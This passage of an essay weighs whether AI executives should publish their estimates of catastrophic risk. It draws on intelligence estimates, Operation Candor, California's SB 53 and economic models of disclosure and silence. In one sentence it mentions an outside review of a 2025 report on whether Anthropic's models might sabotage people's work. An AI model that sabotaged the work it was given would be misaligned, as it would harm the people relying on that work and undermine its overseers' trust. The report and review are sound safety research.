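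They failed, because almost everybody focused on the first clause. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared enrichment of uranium, which the United States was trying to stop. The next judgment was that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a great victory, and Bush observed that support for new sanctions faded in Europe, Russia and China.

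This was a real drawback of publishing a judgment, but Treverton blamed missing context that was not secret. The judgments never explained that Iran's speed in getting a bomb would depend on how quickly it accumulated nuclear material. Designing the weapon was comparatively well understood. The judgments could have included this without exposing a single informant. Their authors had written for senior officials who knew the subject, and by the time Bush decided to publish, rewriting the judgments would have looked like manipulation. Treverton recommended that authors assume their judgments will become public and write accordingly.

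Amodei's 25% estimate has a similar defect, since he gave neither a date nor a clear event. An executive who expects people to repeat her estimate can state the date, the event and any conditions in the same sentence as the number. None of these details would help an attacker.

Some critics objected to the secrecy itself. Phillips (2008) complained in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* that the release contained only a summary and excluded the evidence. *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* observes that people on both sides expressed great confidence although most had read only three redacted pages. Kerr (2007) replied to the doubters in *Iran NIE Example of Solid Analytic Tradecraft* that the agencies were confident in their methods of analysis, a weak answer for anyone who remembered the agencies' errors about Iraq.

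Others had seen the evidence, however. Members of Congress received the classified estimate. Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, recalled keeping two of the officials responsible in his office for several afternoons and telling them to prove their judgment. Senior officials were still repeating the judgment in early 2012, and new information tended to confirm it. Treverton described the political damage at length and mentioned no source that the release had exposed, though an account meant for publication might leave one out.

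### Operation Candor

In the early 1950s, American officials had to decide how much to say about the danger of their own weapons. In April 1952 the State Department formed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel first urged the government not to test a hydrogen bomb, but the government tested one that autumn. The panel then recommended, among other things, that officials be more open with the American people about the nuclear arms race.

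In July 1953, Oppenheimer took a version of this argument to the public in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*. He argued that people with the authority to do so should tell citizens, in numbers, roughly where they stood. He wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. The comparison explained why building more weapons would not make the country safe, but it did not disclose the size of the arsenal or how to build a bomb.

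The administration had already taken up the idea. *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor* recounts that President Dwight Eisenhower and his National Security Council approved Operation Candor in May 1953, after Oppenheimer and the engineer Vannevar Bush suggested it. Officials planned a series of radio and television talks, which Eisenhower would open and close. They wanted a well-informed public that would still support whatever the government needed to do.

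The talks never took place. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that summer, was wary of telling the Soviet Union anything about the arsenal. Eisenhower also found the early drafts, with their descriptions of attack and retaliation, too bleak to broadcast. In December he gave the United Nations his "Atoms for Peace" speech instead. He said that atomic bombs had become more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. Then he proposed international cooperation on peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

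The government eventually told people how dangerous the weapons were while keeping their designs secret. This took most of a year, partly because the judgment was frightening as well as sensitive. Oppenheimer also wanted the public to know something about the quantity of weapons, not just an estimate of the danger, and Strauss could reasonably say that an enemy might use that information. Strauss's objection would have been much weaker if a president had said only that he thought a nuclear war was likely within 20 years.

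### What AI developers may redact

Some AI laws now make a similar separation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

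Normally every three months, the developer must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law because legislators thought they might contain information that could threaten public safety.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes only when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was true. The hashes that Anthropic publishes for withheld vulnerability reports serve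 a similar purpose.

Suppose a risk report included the sentence "Our chief executive puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 25%." None of those grounds seems to let the company remove it. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and no competitor can build anything with her opinion. The number also doesn't reveal a weakness in the company's computers. The company could claim that public safety required removing it, but it would then have to identify a way the estimate could do harm. The most plausible is that a sudden change in the estimate would reveal a breakthrough, which might justify temporarily removing one year's figure.

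However, a company doesn't need a ground for redacting an overall estimate if it never writes one. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments of particular models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Hubinger's estimate, by contrast, covered every company's models over a decade. No provision requires anyone to publish such an estimate, though none treats it as too dangerous to publish.

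The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely labels her estimate as a personal guess is unlikely to mislead anyone, though a cautious lawyer might still cite the rule as a reason to avoid numbers. A company that calls the risk from its model "very low" when its own assessment shows otherwise is much more likely to break the rule. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, so the rule may not deter much.

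California's whistleblower protections also distinguish evidence from opinion, though less helpfully. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe their information discloses a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation of the law. The provisions don't protect a researcher who only tells the public that he puts the chance of extinction above 10%. He may still say it, but he would have to rely on other protections if his employer retaliated.

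New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar to California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 let a developer redact its published safety protocol to protect public safety, trade secrets, privacy or information that other laws already control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's. Neither state's exceptions clearly cover an opinion about overall risk.

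Many leading developers have signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on the safety of each of their most capable models. Where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, they also publish a summary, from which they may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. An overall estimate of risk would not help anyone get past a safeguard. But "sensitive commercial information" is a looser phrase than "trade secrets", and a company might apply it to an estimate that would frighten its customers. Omitting the estimate for that reason would protect the company's sales without benefiting the public.

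In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, proposed a similar line in a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with the public, regulators and the company's board, as long as they appropriately protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Under this proposal, an employee could not publish a training method but could say that they thought the work might end in disaster.

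The signatories also asked companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit disparagement over risk-related concerns. Such an agreement can cover an opinion, because it restricts criticism whether or not the critic reveals a secret. It is therefore useful for protecting a company's reputation but poorly suited to preventing attacks. A former employee could break it by calling the company reckless, even though a terrorist would learn nothing from the remark.

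### Trusting a judgment without its evidence

Even if an executive explains everything that is safe to explain, some evidence will remain private, and she will be asking the public to trust her about it. People might refuse because, as the Iraq white paper shows, secret evidence can be weak and the people who have seen it may all be wrong.

One remedy is to let an independent reviewer read the confidential evidence. Anthropic has allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to read risk reports with little or nothing removed and publish its own opinion. When METR reviewed a 2025 report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, it agreed that the risk was very low but criticized parts of the argument. Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, also provides for outside experts to review some risk reports in full or nearly in full.

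A reader can give partial weight to a company's judgment without seeing the evidence behind it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive has strong private evidence of danger, and that an executive with such evidence would be three times as likely to announce a high estimate as one without it. Hearing a high estimate should raise her 20% to about 43%. If an independent reviewer then confirms that the evidence is strong, and she thinks he would be four times as likely to say so if it were strong than if it were weak, she should raise it to 75%. If she thinks the executive would announce a high estimate in any case, as marketing, the announcement by itself should leave her at 20%.

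Outside review also has limits, because the company usually chooses the reviewer and decides what they see, and a reviewer who hopes for more work may hesitate to be harsh. Access alone also achieves little. Treverton remarked that members of Congress like to request intelligence estimates but do not necessarily read them. Amodei proposed requiring government agencies or officially authorized organizations to test the most powerful models, and allowing the government to block a release that posed unacceptable risks. The public would have better reason to believe the results if a company couldn't avoid the tests or choose who ran them.

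Reviewers can confirm that a model passed a test of dangerous capabilities, but they have no special ability to predict whether governments will act in time or rival companies will slow down. The public doesn't need a reviewer for those parts of a risk estimate, because the evidence is mostly open and anyone can argue about it.

Readers also can't verify a single estimate by waiting for the outcome. The judgment about Iran gained credibility as later information confirmed it, but a 25% chance of catastrophe is compatible with either outcome, and a catastrophe may leave nobody alive to assess the estimate. Readers can instead check the same person's narrower predictions, such as Amodei's warning about the internet, which covers a period ending in September 2027. If an executive makes several forecasts like this and honestly reports the ones she got wrong, people have some basis for deciding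 how much to trust the estimate they can't check.

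## What silence achieves and what it conveys

Premise 4 claims that an executive's silence would prevent the harm her estimate could do. If it wouldn't, she has no reason to withhold the estimate. Silence about a secret method often does prevent harm. If ten scientists know how to make a dangerous virus and none of them publishes, an attacker has to work it out for himself.

### One release is enough

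The ten scientists may still fail to keep the secret, even if they are all careful and mean well, because it gets out if any one of them publishes. Suppose publishing would do more harm than good, but each scientist, judging independently, has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

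*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. If N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as the group grows. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and in a large group that person has probably overestimated the benefits. Until the late 1970s, apparently only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm.

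The remedy is to defer to others. If the ten scientists agree to publish only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 65% to about one in 6,800, provided their errors are independent. When a vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person imagine how the vote would go. A scientist can also require a larger expected benefit before she publishes, because her choice matters only if all the others have decided against publishing, and they may have had good reasons. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if her estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in her estimates.

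The unilateralist's curse hardly arises when an AI executive decides whether to disclose her own risk estimate, because only she, and perhaps a few people she has confided in, can reveal it. The curse therefore gives her little reason to defer to colleagues who keep their estimates private.

Many people could reveal that insiders fear a catastrophe, and many already have, so one more person's silence protects nobody. Amodei, Hubinger and Musk have given estimates of the risk, and many researchers have done so in surveys. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees called for tools to slow automated AI development.

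The many estimates already published also reduce what the public gains from one more, which matters for premise 3, the claim that the harm of speaking outweighs the public's interest in hearing. But the gain probably shrinks less than the harm does, because an executive's own estimate also shows how much danger she is willing to impose on other people, which the public can't learn from a survey of researchers. Passengers would want to know that their pilot gave the plane a one in four chance of crashing, even if a hundred engineers had already published estimates.

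Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can. Suppose ten AI companies plan to publish their leaders' estimates together, but only if all ten take part. If publication would be useful and each company independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will refuse and block publication. A lone executive who refuses to join should doubt her judgment for the same reason as a lone scientist who wants to publish.

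Deference can also suppress information that people need. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, presumably thought it wrong to do so, and Daniel Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had deferred to them. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, relies on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also allow that an imagined vote might include outsiders. For AI, the outsiders are people who might die in the catastrophe, and it is hard to believe that most of them would vote against being told how likely it is.

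### What listeners infer from a refusal

Silence may also fail because listeners try to guess the reason for it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can keep quiet about his product's faults but cannot lie about them. If the buyer is sceptical enough, the salesman discloses everything relevant. Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year, and economists call the process unraveling.

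Suppose everyone knows that an executive's estimate is 1%, 5%, 10% or 25%, each equally likely, and that she wants the public to think the risk is low. If executives never spoke, listeners would assume the average, 10.25%. An executive who believes 1% or 5% would look better by saying so. One who believes 10% would lower the listeners' estimate by only a quarter of a point, and might not bother. But once listeners realize that an executive at 1% or 5% would have spoken, they conclude that a silent one believes either 10% or 25%, which averages 17.5%. The executive at 10% now has a good reason to speak. Only the one at 25% stays silent, so listeners can work out her estimate exactly.

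If real listeners reasoned like this, an executive who kept quiet to avoid alarming people would alarm them as much as if she had stated her estimate. But the proof assumes that nobody can misreport. Nobody can check what an executive believes the way a buyer can test a product, so one who privately puts the risk at 25% could say 1%. Listeners who know this will give less weight to low estimates, so honest optimists will gain less by announcing theirs.

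Unraveling can also fail because people have other reasons to decline. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes two standard ones: disclosure may have drawbacks for the speaker, or listeners may be unsure whether the silent person knows anything. Altman and Hassabis both gave a version of the second when they said nobody could know the figure.

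Imagine 80 executives, 20 with each of the four beliefs. Half of each group refuse to answer on principle. The other half speak unless they believe 25%. That leaves 50 silent executives, of whom 20 believe 25% and ten believe each of the lower figures. Their average estimate is 13.2%, only about three points above the average for all 80. A listener who hears a refusal should therefore become slightly more worried, but would be wrong to assume that the executive believes 25%.

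In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) studied disclosure when only the speaker knows how much it would cost her, for instance through lawsuits or trouble with regulators and competitors. They found that even where full disclosure is a stable outcome, there is usually another stable outcome in which some speakers strategically withhold information.

The four beliefs show how this can happen. Suppose that, for an executive, speaking is as bad as having the public think the risk is ten percentage points higher. If listeners expect nobody to speak, they take silence to mean 10.25%. Even the executive who believes 1% then stays silent, because speaking would be as bad as the public believing 11%. If listeners expect everyone but the most worried executive to speak, they take silence to mean 25%. The executive who believes 10% then speaks, because speaking is only as bad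 as the public believing 20%. Either pattern can persist. Refusals are common among AI leaders now, so one more reveals little, but a refusal would reveal far more if most of the large companies published an estimate every year.

Silence may even hide an unusually low estimate. *Silence is Safest*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, shows that cautious speakers who don't know what their audience wants to hear stay silent when their information is extreme and speak when it is middling. An AI executive, for example, may face investors who would welcome a 1% estimate of catastrophic risk and safety researchers who would think it foolish. If her own estimate is 1% or 25%, stating it risks pleasing one audience and losing the other, so she may prefer to say nothing.

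In practice, people seem to infer too little from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 324 people play 45 rounds of a disclosure game. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should report everything except perhaps a 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. Senders reported 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but they reported 2s only 44.5% of the time.

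Senders were right to stay silent, because receivers overestimated the numbers they withheld. In a version with numbers up to ten, receivers guessed 3.4 on average when the sender was silent, while the true average was 2.6. Receivers became more sceptical if they learned the secret number after each round, but nobody will get feedback like that about an executive's private estimate. So the public will probably find a refusal to share it more reassuring than they should. That helps an executive who wants to avoid causing fear, but it makes it harder to say that her silence deceives nobody.

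An executive who wants to reveal as little as possible about her estimate of catastrophic risk would have to refuse consistently to give one. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), a US government agency that withholds a record normally confirms that the record exists. If even its existence is sensitive, the agency will "neither confirm nor deny" it, ordinarily without searching. The executive could similarly say every year that she never gives estimates, but she would have to do so even when her estimate was flattering. If a company suddenly forbade its staff to discuss the odds, people who had ignored the estimates would wonder what had prompted the ban. Bostrom warns about this kind of clumsy suppression.

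### Withholding and misleading

Even if the hazard argument succeeds, it does not entitle an executive to announce a false estimate or offer reassurance she does not believe.

A false estimate can do more damage than none. Suppose a safety requirement is worth imposing if the risk of catastrophe is above 8%. A regulator who hears nothing from the executive might rely on the average of 10.25% and impose it. If she tells him the risk is 1% when she believes it is 25%, he may drop it. Her false reassurance also differs from lies that seem justified in some emergencies, such as lying to a murderer to protect his intended victim, because it deceives the people in danger.

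It is harder to say when a true but incomplete statement becomes dishonest. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour took a strict view in a 2023 Alignment Forum post. They had met many people who privately thought AI development should stop but publicly argued for something milder, to seem reasonable and keep their influence. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably led others to believe false things. They also claimed that many heads of AI companies say in private that progress would stop in a saner world, but won't say so openly because it would make it harder for them to compete.

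Several commenters objected to the word. One observed that people can campaign for partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding that world peace would be better still. Another agreed with nearly all of the post but distinguished lying from omission. His example was advocates who warn about AI-designed bioweapons, which they sincerely fear, but don't mention AI takeover, which they fear more, because it sounds too strange. He didn't consider this a lie, but he would consider it one if they were asked directly about takeover and implied that the risk was lower than they believed.

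That seems the better test, and it is more demanding for executives than for most people, because journalists ask them directly. An executive who says "I won't give a figure" passes. She fails if she answers a question about extinction with "Our latest model did well in its safety tests," expecting listeners to conclude that she isn't worried, even if the statement is true. Leahy and Alfour are right that the effect on listeners matters, but under their definition, even a person who says nothing would be at fault whenever the public drew the wrong conclusion.

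A statement from inside Anthropic suggests that the public may be drawing the wrong conclusion. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, responded to Coxon's resignation in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Coxon had also written that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over.

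Marks gave no figures, and he presumably knows his own company better than the others. He was endorsing Coxon's thread, so the two accounts are not fully independent. But both men had worked among the people they described, and Marks kept his job, so he had more to lose by exaggerating. If he is right, a senior person's silence suggests worry rather than calm.

His account also makes silence less useful to the executives. When a chief executive declines to comment, Marks's description becomes some of the best evidence of what she thinks, though it is secondhand and covers a whole class of people. She has a reason to speak up if she is less worried than he suggests, and if she is just as worried, her silence hides only how worried she is. Marks said all this, and explained that developers continue because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals, without disclosing anything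 an attacker could use.

### What frankness can cost

Openness can still make people less candid. The Federal Reserve transcripts mentioned earlier are the best-known evidence. Staff had long recorded the meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then destroyed. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish these and future transcripts after a five-year delay.

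Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), could therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said afterwards. Greenspan usually presented his proposal first and then asked for other views. Using transcripts from 1989 to 1997, the researchers found that members became less likely to disagree with him aloud once they knew the public would eventually read their words. This held after allowing for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Members' votes, which had always been public, did not change.

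A committee's votes are a poor substitute for spoken disagreement, because they can make its members look far more united to outsiders than they are. The University of Texas at Austin (2025) describes research showing that members often arrive at meetings with very different views about what to do, although few vote against the final decision.

But publication also had a good effect. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) analysed the same change with software that identifies the topics people discuss, and found that meetings became more scripted and less interactive. The researchers also compared newer members with experienced ones, because newcomers have more reason to worry about their reputations. When deciding on interest rates, newcomers interrupted less and used less dissenting language. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, for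 which members could prepare, they cited more numbers and covered more topics. Their colleagues, especially Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the topics they raised. The researchers concluded that the incentive to prepare was at least as important as the pressure to conform.

An AI company that published every researcher's estimate by name might see both effects. People would think harder about their figures, but a junior researcher who privately believed 40% might say 10% because the chief executive had. The company could reduce this pressure by collecting written estimates before the chief executive announced hers, and publishing only the spread, without names. The chief executive also has a board and investors, who may want a lower number from her.

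People outside the company can discourage frankness too. After Hubinger and Marks spoke, Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, told readers they should be angry, accused the companies of bragging, and welcomed Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. If a company loses customers because its staff describe the danger honestly, while a quieter competitor loses none, other companies will learn to keep quiet. The public would then have less warning next time, which is a real harm to them, unlike the embarrassment itself.

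It is too early to say whether the reaction has silenced anyone. The proposed boycott covered both companies, so it would not have rewarded the quieter one, and most of the anger was about what the companies are building. People who learn that a company thinks its product could kill them will ask why it continues, and there would be little point in telling them if they could not react. But critics who want honest estimates should avoid condemning a company for giving one. A rule requiring every large developer to publish an estimate would help more, because no company would then stand out for doing so.

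### Between silence and a number

An executive who is uneasy about giving an exact figure could instead give a range, such as 5% to 25%. This avoids the false precision that Hassabis complained about, and it makes a leak less likely, since her private estimate could rise from 8% to 24% without changing what she says in public. However, listeners may discount the lower end. In Milgrom's example, a wary buyer who is told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard assumes that it barely meets it. If the executive seems eager to make AI look safe, a wary listener will likewise take "5% to 25%" to mean 25%. She can reduce this problem by adding her best guess, but she would then be giving an exact figure again.

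A verbal judgment is easier to give than a number but less useful. One person may call a 3% chance of extinction "very low" because extinction probably won't happen, while another would find that chance intolerable. Someone who wants to sound calm can exploit that ambiguity. Words are most helpful alongside a number, to explain which event the speaker means and what might prevent it.

A scheduled statement, such as the January estimate described earlier, gives the public a number while making a sudden revision less revealing. It also makes silence easier to interpret, because an executive who commits to publishing before she knows whether next year's figure will be flattering can't speak only when the news is good. If several companies published on the same day, none would attract all the headlines, and readers could see how far their leaders disagreed.

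If an urgent change can't wait for the scheduled date but might expose a secret, she could inform the government confidentially. Officials could then ask for evidence that she could not safely show a journalist, and respond before competitors learned that anything had happened. But voters would learn nothing, so they could not judge whether the officials had responded sensibly. Confidential disclosure therefore suits the version of premise 2 about leaking secrets much better than the fear that an estimate will upset people, because that fear would justify keeping the public uninformed indefinitely.

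Such secrecy should end on a fixed date. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long, because half the period covered by a ten-year estimate would pass before the public could read it. A few months would often be enough for a company to secure a breakthrough or announce it. An official who already has the figure could also check that the company later publishes the same one.
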